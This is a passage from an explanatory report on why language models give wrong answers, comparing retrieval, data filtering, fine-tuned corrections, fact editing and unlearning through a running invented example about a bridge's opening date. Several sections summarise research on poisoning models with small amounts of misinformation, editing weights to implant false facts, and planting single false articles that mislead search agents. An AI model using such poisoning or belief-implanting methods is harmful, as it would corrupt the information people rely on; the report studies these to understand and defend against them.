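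A third rule is to trust whichever source the model is more confident about. If this picks the right source in 80% of the 34 cases where exactly one is right, the model gets 63 + 27.2, or about 90. In general, if memory is right with probability m, the page with probability d, and the rule picks correctly with probability q, then

accuracy = md + q[d(1 − m) + m(1 − d)]

With m at 70% and q at 80%, the best rule depends on the quality of the pages:

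| Pages that are right | Always trust the page | Always trust memory | Trust the more confident source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 70% | 92% |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 75% |

Always trusting the retrieved document is sensible when the collection is well kept. Comparing confidence helps only when a fair number of documents are wrong.

Comparing confidence also works badly when the model has learned something false, because it can be very confident in the falsehood. Any method that helps a model reject false pages can also make it reject correct pages that contradict its false beliefs. If the model has learned false answers to 100 questions and the retrieved pages are right 90% of the time, always trusting the page gives 90 correct answers. If the model is more confident in its memory in two-thirds of the conflicts, choosing the more confident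 answer gives only 30.

The formula assumes that a model answers correctly whenever both sources are right. *IRB* (2026), which sorts questions in a similar way, found that no model quite managed this. Retrieval can also raise overall accuracy while making some correct answers wrong. *CC-VQA* (2026) reports that, in a system that answers questions about images, retrieval raised accuracy by 16.82% but introduced errors in 10.53% of the cases the model had previously got right.

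### From ignoring documents to believing them

Early researchers worried that models would ignore what they read. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) tested this by replacing the answer in a passage with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. A model trained on real Google queries gave the memorised answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on questions about news did so up to 75% of the time. Larger models did this more often. Training on altered passages almost eliminated the behaviour.

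Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the swapped names were too easy to detect because the rest of the passage still fitted the original answer. They had ChatGPT write complete passages supporting a different answer, and models then mostly switched to that answer. When GPT-4 was given two such passages and none supporting its original answer, it kept its original answer only about 9% of the time.

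The result changed when GPT-4 was given evidence for both answers. It kept its original answer 65% of the time when there was one passage for each answer, and 91% of the time when two passages supported its answer and one contradicted it. For the most popular subjects, it kept its answer about 80% of the time even when the evidence was evenly split. These figures include questions that GPT-4 had originally got wrong, so it kept wrong answers as well as correct ones.

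A search on a learned falsehood is likely to return mixed evidence. A model usually learns a falsehood because many pages repeat it, and those pages may still be online. If dozens of websites copied the travel guide, a search could return two of them along with the town history, and both the model's memory and most of the results would then favour 1913. It is therefore too optimistic to assume that memory and retrieved pages fail independently for learned falsehoods.

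Wu and colleagues were the first of these groups to set correct documents against wrong memories and false documents against correct ones on a large scale. They used 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news. The figures show how often each model adopted the document's answer:

| | Memory wrong, document right | Memory right, document wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 31.3% |
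| Claude Sonnet | 88.1% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.0% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 60.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 | 79.3% | 52.9% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted correct documents equally often, but GPT-4o accepted false ones almost twice as often as Claude Opus did. A model can therefore readily accept corrections without accepting errors as readily. For both models, though, the rate for correct documents probably overstates how well retrieval corrects falsehoods learned in training. GPT-4o answered only 9% of the news questions correctly without a document, so many of its wrong answers must have been guesses about events missing from its training data, and a model should give up a guess more readily than something it learned.

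Models followed the document less often when they were more confident in their own answer. In the subject where confidence mattered most, each 10-percentage-point rise in the probability the model gave its own answer lowered the chance of following the document by 4.5 points. Models also followed the document less often when the altered value in it was further from the truth.

Wu and colleagues then tested a version of the confidence rule. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to its answers with and without the document, and adjusted for the generally higher probabilities of answers given with documents. They kept whichever answer ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Errors from following false documents fell by about two-thirds, but errors from rejecting correct ones quadrupled. Accuracy rose overall partly because Wu and colleagues had deliberately included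 many false documents. The same rule could lower accuracy in a collection with few false documents.

### What current models do

Current models follow a lone document almost without exception. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions, mostly about creative works, and gave them a one-sentence document with a false answer. One sentence named David Nutter as the director of a film by Gus Trikonis. In a second test, the model answered from memory first and then saw the sentence as a new source that disagreed. In a third, on 100 of the questions, the instruction told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The figures show how often models adopted the false answer:

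| | Document alone | After answering, obscure subject | After answering, well-known subject | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

Most of the models were no more likely to keep a correct answer than a wrong one. In a variant where the prompt included GPT-5.5's earlier answer, the model adopted the false answer on 98.3% of the questions it had got wrong and 98.2% of those it had got right. Only Llama clearly kept its correct answers more often than its wrong ones.

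All the documents were false, so the experiment does not directly measure how often a correct page fixes an error. But a model that accepts nearly any single sentence will presumably accept a true one. The resistance on well-known subjects is more worrying, because a falsehood that dozens of websites repeat may be stored as firmly as a well-known fact. Jeripity Venkata used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a fact had appeared in a model's training data. Even on well-known subjects, though, GPT-5.5 changed its answers 71% of the time.

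The instruction had a larger effect than any other factor in the study. However, a model told to use its own knowledge is just as likely to keep a falsehood it learned as a correct fact.

A model may be less likely to keep to what it learned when a retrieved document contradicts it plausibly. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) gave models full passages and told them to rely only on what they already knew. GPT-5.2 gave its own answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder, a plausible contradiction attributes them to the pull of Mars's gravity, and an implausible one attributes them to a dance party.

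GPT-5.2 did far worse in this test than GPT-5.5 did in Jeripity Venkata's, but the two tests used different models, instructions and documents. Jeripity Venkata used single sentences with randomly chosen names. The plausible passages in this test came from datasets in which each question has more than one acceptable answer, so a model that followed one was not necessarily making a factual error. However, full passages are closer than single sentences to what a search returns.

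When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted what the model had learned than when the passage agreed with it. An accurate page may look implausible to a model that has learned a falsehood, so judging by plausibility can also lead the model away from the truth.

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a false passage relevant to the question lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points for every model and task tested, and that the passage's rhetorical style made little difference.

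The sixth step is therefore too strong. A retrieved page can usually override what a current model learned, at least when it is the only page supplied and the user asks for the fact directly. But because the model's answer then follows the page, the page needs to be accurate.

### Where the correction does not reach

Even after an assistant has read the town history and correctly answered "1931", its weights still favour 1913, so it can give the wrong year again whenever it answers without searching.

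Assistants seem least likely to search when a question looks familiar. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested this in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* with 200 questions about recent news and 200 about widely known facts. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for over 90% of the news questions but only 1% of the others. Grok had instructions to search only for current information or obscure facts, but GPT-5 mini behaved the same way without them.

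The wording of the questions explains part of the pattern. More than half of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent". Without a cue, both models' scores fell from about 0.84 to 0.58 on a measure that mainly rewards searching and then answering correctly. The study is small and did not test falsehoods the models had learned. Still, a question about an old bridge has no such cue, and a model whose training data repeats "1913" many times may treat the date as common knowledge.

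A user may also ask a question that depends on the false fact without asking for the fact itself. Someone who asks whether people could drive across the Velmore Bridge in 1920 will get a "yes" from a model that learned the date as 1913. To answer correctly, the model has to find the right date and reason from it instead of the date in its weights.

Models have difficulty reasoning from information that contradicts what they learned. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a premise and asked a yes-or-no question that required one or two further steps of reasoning. When the premise agreed with what the models had learned, they answered correctly at least 90% of the time. When it contradicted what they had learned, as in the claim that heavy rain makes deserts expand, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level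 of chance. These premises were hypothetical, and a model might give more weight to a retrieved page from a reliable source.

*Misinformation Without Triggers* gives more direct evidence that a learned falsehood can appear in answers to other questions. It describes models trained on Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, 183 people faced legal action, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. When the models were asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, 15 of their 36 answers said that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 were responses to prompts that did not mention arson. A user who asks for a general briefing has no particular reason to check that claim, and a search about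 the fires may not return a page that corrects it.

In a separate experiment, *Misinformation Without Triggers* reports that models trained on false capital cities gave the right capitals again after further training on true statements, but still made worse choices in a game that depended on knowing the capitals. Retrieval doesn't change a model's weights as that training did, so there is little reason to expect a retrieved page to improve such choices more. Neither this experiment nor the one by Yamin and colleagues tested a retrieved correction, so the size of the problem for assistants that search is still unknown.

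### False pages in the search results

Assistants repeated false web content before chatbots became popular. In November 2020, Amazon opened an inquiry after Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers drawn from misleading websites. In 2024, Google's AI summaries recommended eating rocks and putting glue on pizza. Wu and colleagues presume that the search had returned erroneous or satirical pages. The model's training data surely contained enough information to establish that rocks are not food, so a false document seems to have overridden what the model had learned correctly.

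A retrieved error can also affect later steps in a task. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a system whose model had stored the correct value of an identifier. A web search returned a wrong value, and another part of the system used that value in a calculation, so the final result was wrong.

Controlled experiments show that a single false article can sharply lower a model's accuracy. For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four artificial internets with 15,476 articles about invented people, companies and events, and removed questions that GPT-5 could often answer without searching. They then placed one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although the truthful articles were still available and the model could search as often as it needed. It rarely searched more when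 sources disagreed, and it remained confident when it was wrong.

*DRNoise* (2026) describes a similar test on newer models. One of its 100 tasks asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. No document states the answer, but it can be worked out from two separate sets of records. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking trade article that named the wrong supplier.

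| | Correct without the false document | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

The models often found the accurate records but still gave the article's answer. Telling them to verify claims reduced the loss of accuracy but did not eliminate it. With different research software, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 48 percentage points instead of 66, so the design of the system matters as well as the model.

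The test is deliberately hard, because the only document that answers the question directly is false. A search about the Velmore Bridge would probably find at least one page that plainly gives 1931. The facts in both experiments were invented, so the models had learned nothing that could contradict the false document. The experiments therefore measure how a false page affects a model that depends entirely on its search results, which is the situation retrieval is meant to help with.

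Retrieval moves part of the data-quality problem from the training set to the index, which is much easier to correct. A company that finds the travel guide in its own document collection can delete it, and the next answer can change without retraining. But nobody can clean the open web this way, and the search engine's ranking determines which pages the model reads.

A false page may also need less repetition to do harm in an index than in training data. One false page was enough in both experiments, whereas a model normally has to be trained on a fact several times to learn it. However, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that small amounts of medical misinformation in training data can increase harmful answers. Cleaning only the training data would leave the false pages in the index, so a model that had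 never been trained on the travel guide would still search for the opening date of the Velmore Bridge, find one of the copies and answer "1913".

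## What does cleaning the training data cure?

Retrieving a page leaves the false answer 1913 in the model's weights. The obvious alternative is to change the weights or the training data, which developers can do in five ways. The first two keep the falsehood out of the model, and the other three deal with it after the model has learned it.

| Method | What the developer changes | Main drawback |
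|---|---|---|
| Filtering before training | The data, before the model learns anything | The filter removes some good text and misses some bad text |
| Retraining without the false documents | The data, followed by a new training run | It can cost as much as the original training |
| Further training on corrections | Many weights, each by a little | The model may give the right answer but still get related questions wrong |
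| Editing a single fact | A small set of weights | Related answers may not change to match |
| Unlearning | The weights behind the unwanted answer | It puts nothing in the answer's place, and further training can undo it |

### Filtering a subject out of the data

Filtering works well for keeping a model ignorant of a whole subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text on areas of biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models knew little about the subject and did as well as the unfiltered model on general tests. The knowledge was also hard to restore, even with further training on up to 300 million tokens of text on the subject.

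In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared dropping whole documents with dropping only the medical tokens inside them. Both methods brought the largest models down to about chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on exams in other subjects. Dropping tokens removed more medical knowledge for the same loss of knowledge in biology, a neighbouring subject they wanted to keep. For the Velmore Bridge, a token-level filter could delete the false date from the travel guide and keep the rest of the page.

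But both teams filtered by subject, which doesn't require checking whether a text is true. A classifier can recognise medical text from its vocabulary. "The Velmore Bridge opened in 1913" and "The Velmore Bridge opened in 1931" differ only in the year, so a filter needs the right date to identify the false one. A developer who has a reliable source for the date can check pages against it, but could also just let the model retrieve that source.

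O'Brien and colleagues found that their models trained on filtered data could still use the removed information when it appeared in the input, for example through a search tool. Retrieval can therefore fill a gap left by filtering.

### After the model has learned the falsehood

Retraining without the false documents is the most thorough repair, but the developer first has to find those documents, and the tracing methods described earlier do worst on claims that many pages repeat. Deleting the pages that state a claim may also not be enough. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the text supporting facts that a model had learned, then trained a new model on the remaining data. The new model still got about 60% of those facts right. Those facts were true, but a falsehood could survive in the same way if other pages imply it.

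Continuing to train the existing model takes less compute than training a new one, but leaving a falsehood out of the new data does not remove it from the model. *Misinformation Without Triggers* reports this result for models that had learned false capital cities. After 2,048 more training updates on text that never mentioned the relevant countries, the number of prompts answered with a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals did suppress the false answers.

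The same researchers tested whether the correction carried over to decisions that depend on the fact. They built a game in which a simple program picks a country's capital from eight cards. The program asks the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and uses a fixed rule to choose a card based on the answers. After correction, the models preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but the program picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. With models trained only on the true capitals before the same corrective training, the program picked the right card 88.4% of the time.

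The models picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. They had become bad at answering this kind of question at all, rather than returning to the old falsehood. The damage was much smaller when the original training had included the true statements alongside the false ones. In that case, the program picked the right card 82.7% of the time after correction. Real training data usually contains the truth somewhere, so the milder result is probably the better guide, though the correction experiments used a single model.

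Training on accurate text can make a model less accurate. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes three models of about 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text about people, plots or medical terms and tested on subjects outside the training set. The share of supported claims rose in seven of the nine combinations of model and topic, though sometimes only slightly. It fell for two models on plots, from 47% to 26% for Llama 2 and from 29% to 21% for Gemma.

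The models did best when trained on their own answers, after the researchers removed claims that a classifier had labeled false based on the model's internal activity. This raised Llama 2's share for plots to 59%, although the training data was less accurate than Wikipedia. Answers also became shorter in most cases, but the researchers kept the amount of training text similar across methods to allow for this. Earlier studies of short answers had found that correct but unfamiliar facts can make a model less accurate, plausibly because they train it to state things it has not stored. Clean data can therefore encourage fabrication, which supports the argument's second step, that cleaning will not stop it.

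### Editing one fact, and unlearning

Editing methods look for the weights that connect a subject to an answer and change only those. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* inserted false biomedical facts by altering 1.1% of a model's weights, tested the method on 1,025 such facts, and found that the model did as well as before on other biomedical tasks. A developer could presumably use an edit to replace a false answer with a true one.

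However, an edit may change little beyond the answer itself. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false facts, one at a time, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared a recent editing method with persuasive instructions in the prompt and with further training on documents written as if the fact were true. Then they gave the model tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The edited models often repeated one part of the false story and failed to apply it elsewhere. If corrections made by editing work the same way, the model might say that the Velmore Bridge opened in 1931 and still say that people could drive across it in 1920.

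Unlearning means training a finished model to lose a piece of knowledge, usually while rewarding it for keeping the rest. Current methods seem to suppress knowledge more than they erase it. O'Brien and colleagues report that at most a few hundred steps of further training can undo existing safeguards of this general kind. In Rathi and Radford's tests, knowledge was ten times harder to restore after filtering than after a leading unlearning method. Those tests concern deliberate attempts to restore dangerous knowledge. Nobody is likely to try to restore a false date for a bridge, but if the date is still in the weights, routine training on something else might bring it back.

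### How firmly a model holds what it learned

A model that has learned a falsehood can keep to it even when challenged or given time to think. Slocum and colleagues tested this on the models they had trained with 40,000 synthetic documents for each false fact. They told the models that their recent training had included something false and that they should answer from first principles. They also had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, argue against the fact for four turns. The trained models mostly kept to the false fact and often argued back with supporting details.

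Longer reasoning made almost no difference. In its reasoning, one Qwen3 model listed 350°F as the common advice for cakes, compared it with 450°F, and still answered 450°F. Models given the false fact only in their instructions dropped it much more readily. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar difference for a model trained to accept whatever facts its prompt lists. This training worked better than simply prompting an ordinary model, but the facts held up less well under push-back than facts that other models had learned from 10,000 documents each.

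The exception was claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A model that learned the 1913 date from the travel guide would have no such reason to doubt it, because 1913 is a plausible date for a bridge. Asking the model to think harder helps with recall failures, but it is therefore a poor remedy for a plausible falsehood that the model has learned.

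These results are more encouraging for further training on corrections. If training on documents can replace a true fact with a plausible false one, it should also be able to do the reverse, though Slocum and colleagues did not try it. They found that varying the documents helped considerably in getting a model to apply a fact to related questions. The models in *Misinformation Without Triggers* learned their false capitals from short statements built on fixed templates. They preferred the false capital on at least 95.8% of direct questions, but the program chose it in the game only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often. A model might therefore apply a correction to more related questions if it comes in many forms, such as articles, timelines and accounts of the first crossing, than if the developer repeats "The Velmore Bridge opened in 1931" a thousand times.

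### Common misconceptions

The classic falsehoods that models learn are common misconceptions, which the web repeats often. The TruthfulQA benchmark, introduced in 2021, tests models on these misconceptions with 817 questions in 38 categories. *A Survey on Proactive Defense Strategies Against Misinformation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models repeated more of them than smaller ones. This was worrying because developers were then improving their models mainly by making them larger, and it made cleaner data look necessary.

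OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base version of GPT-4 did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, but improved greatly after post-training with human feedback. Both versions of GPT-4 had the same pretraining data, so cleaner pretraining data cannot explain the difference. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web, also repeated fewer misconceptions than GPT-3. These results are strong evidence against the sixth step of the argument, which holds that correcting learned falsehoods requires clean data.

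Misconceptions are an easy case, though, for two reasons. The benchmark's questions and answers have been public for years, so newer models may have trained on them, and a high score today is weaker evidence than it was in 2021. Famous misconceptions also have well-known corrections. A model that has learned both the myth and the correction only has to learn to prefer the correction, and feedback from people who know the right answer can teach it that. People giving feedback are unlikely to ask about the Velmore Bridge, and if the travel guide and its copies are the only pages with a date, the model has no better answer to give.

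### A small dose of medical misinformation

Daniel Alber and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) measured how little false data it takes to affect a medical model. When misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, harmful completions rose by 4.8% while scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same, according to a summary in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025). The summary does not give the starting rate, so the 4.8% could be a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. The prompts were also adversarial, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary patient would get a harmful answer.

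The result supports the fifth step of the argument, that learned falsehoods come from false data, and shows how hard it would be to clean that data. Suppose 1% of a training set is medical misinformation and a filter removes 99.9% of it. The remaining misinformation equals 0.001% of the original data, about the dose in the experiment. Alber and colleagues found that 27.4% of the medical concepts in their dataset came from unmoderated web sources, so a developer can't simply trust the text's source. The usual tests would not reveal the problem either. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark scores alone cannot be the main sign that a medical model is safe.

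Alber and colleagues' own defence compares the model's output with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of known relationships such as which drug treats which disease. It doesn't change the training data or the weights. This screen caught 91.9% of the harmful output, and about four in five of its alarms were correct, for an F1 score, which combines the two, of 85.7%. A hospital could use it without knowing what the model had trained on, but it catches a false statement only after the model has made it. Artsi and colleagues do not report whether retrieval, different prompts or fine-tuning repaired the poisoned models. They recommend retrieval for hallucinations in general, but hallucination is a different problem from a falsehood the model has learned.

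### Text that is true in one place and false in another

Some falsehoods that models learn come from text a developer could not reasonably delete. Module names that are correct inside a private project are one example, and the Australian bushfire posts are another. In the bushfire case, 183 was the number of people facing legal action, not the number arrested for arson, so a filter that removed every page containing that number would delete the police statement along with the false posts.

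*Misinformation Without Triggers* separates the effects of the number and the wording by testing four rewritten versions of the posts, which gave the number of people as either 24 or 183 and either said "arrests for arson" or described the charges accurately. With the arson wording, 58% of the models' answers claimed that there had been arson arrests, even when the posts gave the correct number, 24. With the accurate wording, none did, whichever number the posts used. The false claims therefore came from wrongly linking the people to arson, which a check for wrong numbers would not have found.

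Checking a model's answers for the number 183 would also miss much of the problem. Of the 15 answers that claimed arson arrests in the main experiment, only seven gave that figure, and others gave 133, 18 or 13. Pages that debunk a myth have to state it, so a filter that removes every page mentioning a misconception would also remove the corrections that post-training relies on.

### What fills the gap

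After successful cleaning, a model doesn't have the false answer, but it may not have the true one either. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to chat, then asked them common health questions. Filtering alone did not teach the models trained without medical tokens to say that they lacked the knowledge. They still produced medical-sounding text, but a judge model rated their answers four times less relevant and coherent than the unfiltered model's, and ten times less correct.

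A developer can separately teach a model to decline questions. Rathi and Radford found that models trained on token-filtered data learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, even though a model may need to know something about a subject to recognise questions it should decline. Their refusals concerned a whole subject, which is easier to recognise than a single missing date. Still, the result suggests that developers who remove a falsehood should also supply the correct fact or train the model to abstain.

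### Fabrications that enter later training data

In this argument, fabrications and learned falsehoods are separate problems with separate remedies, but a fabrication can become a learned falsehood. If a model invents 1924 as the opening date and someone publishes it on a travel website, a later model may learn the date from that site.

Scientific references show this on a large scale because researchers can check whether a cited work exists. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. The researchers looked up each title in large bibliographic databases and then in Google Scholar. Some references had always failed such a search because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers used the failure rate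 from before chatbots became common as a baseline and counted only the failures above it.

By August 2025 the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented citations in these four collections in 2025. Most of the affected papers contained only a few, scattered among real references, so cleaning the data by excluding those papers is impractical.

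The estimate is uncertain, and automated audits can be badly wrong. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdraws its authors' earlier figure of 17% for AI survey papers, because errors in reading references from PDF files can look like invented citations. Zhao and colleagues' baseline removes such errors if they stayed about equally common over time. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares their study with a separate one in *The Lancet*, which found only 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 biomedical papers. That is about half the number Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. The *Lancet* study verified only references with a DOI or PubMed number, which many invented ones may lack, so its count is probably too low.

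The direction of the trend is much clearer than its size. The *Lancet* study also found an increase from 2023 onwards. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that manual checks confirmed three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of one computing-education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

Peer review removes few of these citations. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the invented citations were still there. Google Scholar also has entries for a growing number of invented works, because other papers cite them. A person or model that looks up such a work may then find an entry that seems to confirm it exists.

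Zhao and colleagues warn that future models will learn these citations, since developers often train on the same open collections of papers. They did not test whether any model has done so. A model may not learn a title that appears only once, but authors copy references from one another, and each copy makes it more likely that a model will learn the title. Once a model has learned it, asking again would produce the same title each time, and a search of the training data would find published papers that cite it.

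The steepest rise began in mid-2024, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this may reflect the arrival of AI tools that search the web and add citations automatically. If so, retrieval did not prevent these fabrications and may have helped spread them. The rise could also have come from more researchers starting to use chatbots of any kind, and there is no way to tell from the audit which tool produced a given reference.

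## How should one diagnose a wrong answer and choose the remedy?

Someone who catches a model giving a wrong answer can usually question it again, though nobody can do this with the tool behind a published reference. The tests from the earlier sections then work best in order of effort, easiest first. All of them require the right answer from a source outside the model, because a tester who doesn't know when the Velmore Bridge opened can't tell which test has produced the true date.

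### An order for the tests

1. **Read what the model received.** If a retrieved page gives the right date and the model gave another, the error is a grounding failure, and more facts will not help. If the page gives the wrong date, someone has to correct or remove the page. If no page gives a date, the model did not misread one, but every other cause remains. The tester should switch search off for the next three steps.
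2. **Ask again, about ten times.** Scattered answers make a single dominant falsehood from the training data unlikely, but they fit both a knowledge gap and a recall failure. A stable answer rules out nothing.
3. **Reword the question.** If several wordings produce the right answer, the model probably has the fact. If none does, a gap, a learned falsehood and a stubborn recall failure all remain.
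4. **Let the model think.** A right answer that keeps coming back is good evidence against a gap, unless the model could have worked it out from other facts. If thinking changes nothing, all three causes remain.
5. **Supply a correct passage, in two versions.** The first version stops just before the answer. A model that completes it has probably stored the fact. The second includes the answer. If the model still gets it wrong, it is misreading the passage or holding to something it learned. If it gets it right, retrieval is a workable remedy, but the cause is still open.
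6. **Search the training data, if the developer has published it.** If the false answer is nowhere in the data, a learned falsehood becomes less likely. If it is there, the model may have learned it, but the match does not prove that it did.

Kim and colleagues recommend rewording before adding outside knowledge, because trying a few paraphrases takes little effort and may show that retrieval is unnecessary. *EvalMem* (2026) describes an automated form of the fifth step for assistants with a long-term memory. The method compares a system's answer from its own retrieved text with its answer from text known to contain the evidence. If the second answer is also wrong, the method checks whether the model answered from its weights or reasoned badly from the text.

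### One wrong answer from start to finish

Suppose an assistant with a search tool answers that the Velmore Bridge opened in 1924, but the town history gives 1931. The results below are invented for this example.

| Step | Result | Causes still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Read the log | One page, about the widening in 1958, with no opening date | Gap, recall failure, learned falsehood |
| Ask ten times | "1924" nine times, "1938" once | The same three |
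| Reword ten times | "1924" eight times, "1938" once, "1931" once | The same three |
| Think, ten attempts | "1931" seven times, "1924" three times | Recall failure, learned falsehood; a gap is now unlikely |
| Complete the town history | "1931" | Recall failure, learned falsehood |
| Read the full page | "1931" ten times | No change |
| Search the training data | Impossible, because the developer keeps it secret | No change |

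The single "1931" in the third row is weak evidence that the model knows the date. A model picking at random from twenty plausible years would pick the right one at least once in ten tries about 40% of the time. Seven right answers out of ten are much harder to explain by luck. The model could still have inferred the date, for example from a stored report that the town celebrated the bridge's fiftieth anniversary in 1981, but the completed passage makes it more likely that the date itself is in the weights.

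The tests explain why the model can say "1931" but not why it prefers "1924", which leaves two possible causes. The model may have a default guess that it gives when recall fails, or it may have learned both dates because some website gave 1924. The nine identical answers are consistent with both causes, and only the training data could help decide between them. Someone who just needs the date doesn't have to know the cause, since letting the model think first often helps and giving it the page always works. The cause matters more to the developer, because a website with the false date could also turn up in a search.

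### Why a cure does not identify the cause

If the developer had started with the full page, the model would have answered correctly ten times out of ten, and the developer could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the model had never learned the date. A correct page can fix the answer whether the model never learned the fact, learned it but failed to recall it, or learned something false.

Take 100 wrong answers with known causes. The table shows how many of them each remedy corrects:

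| Cause | Errors | Corrected by a correct page | Corrected by thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | 40 | 38 | 8 |
| Recall failure | 40 | 38 | 20 |
| Learned falsehood | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 94 | 28 |

A remedy's success is evidence about the cause of an error only if the remedy works better on some causes than on others. Gaps caused 40% of the errors at the start and 40% of the errors that the page corrected (38 of 94), so the page's success doesn't help the developer determine whether a given fact was missing. Thinking is more informative, because recall failures make up 40% of all the errors but 71% of those that thinking corrects.

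The figures for the page are invented. The figures for thinking roughly follow the recovery rates that Calderon and colleagues measured for stored and unstored facts. The zero for learned falsehoods simplifies the finding that longer reasoning made almost no difference to them.

Results from Kim and colleagues show the same problem in published methods. The methods that add outside knowledge flagged recoverable and unrecoverable errors at similar rates but corrected the recoverable ones more often. Recoverable errors were also more common. So most of these methods' successes probably came on questions the model could already answer when they were worded differently.

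The same doubt applies to an influential early study, *When Not to Trust Language Models*. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) found that models did badly on questions about little-known people and works, that larger models did hardly any better, and that retrieval helped a great deal. They concluded that the models had not memorised the facts. That may well be true of GPT-3, their strongest model, but they did not test whether it had stored the facts and failed to recall them. Current frontier models store most rare facts from Wikipedia.

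### When to answer, think, search or abstain

A model that is about to answer has no correct date to compare with. It has to choose from its own confidence. Kalai and colleagues propose a rule for tests that would make the choice explicit. The question states a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, its expected score is

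p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain. (The 2025 version of the paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

The same arithmetic extends to thinking and searching if each has a price. Suppose that a model is 60% sure of a date, thinking costs 0.05 points and would make it 80% sure, and a search costs 0.1 points and would make it 95% sure if it finds a good page. With the penalty at 3:

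| Choice | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Answer at once | −0.60 |
| Abstain | 0 |
| Think, then answer | 0.15 |
| Search, find a good page, then answer | 0.70 |
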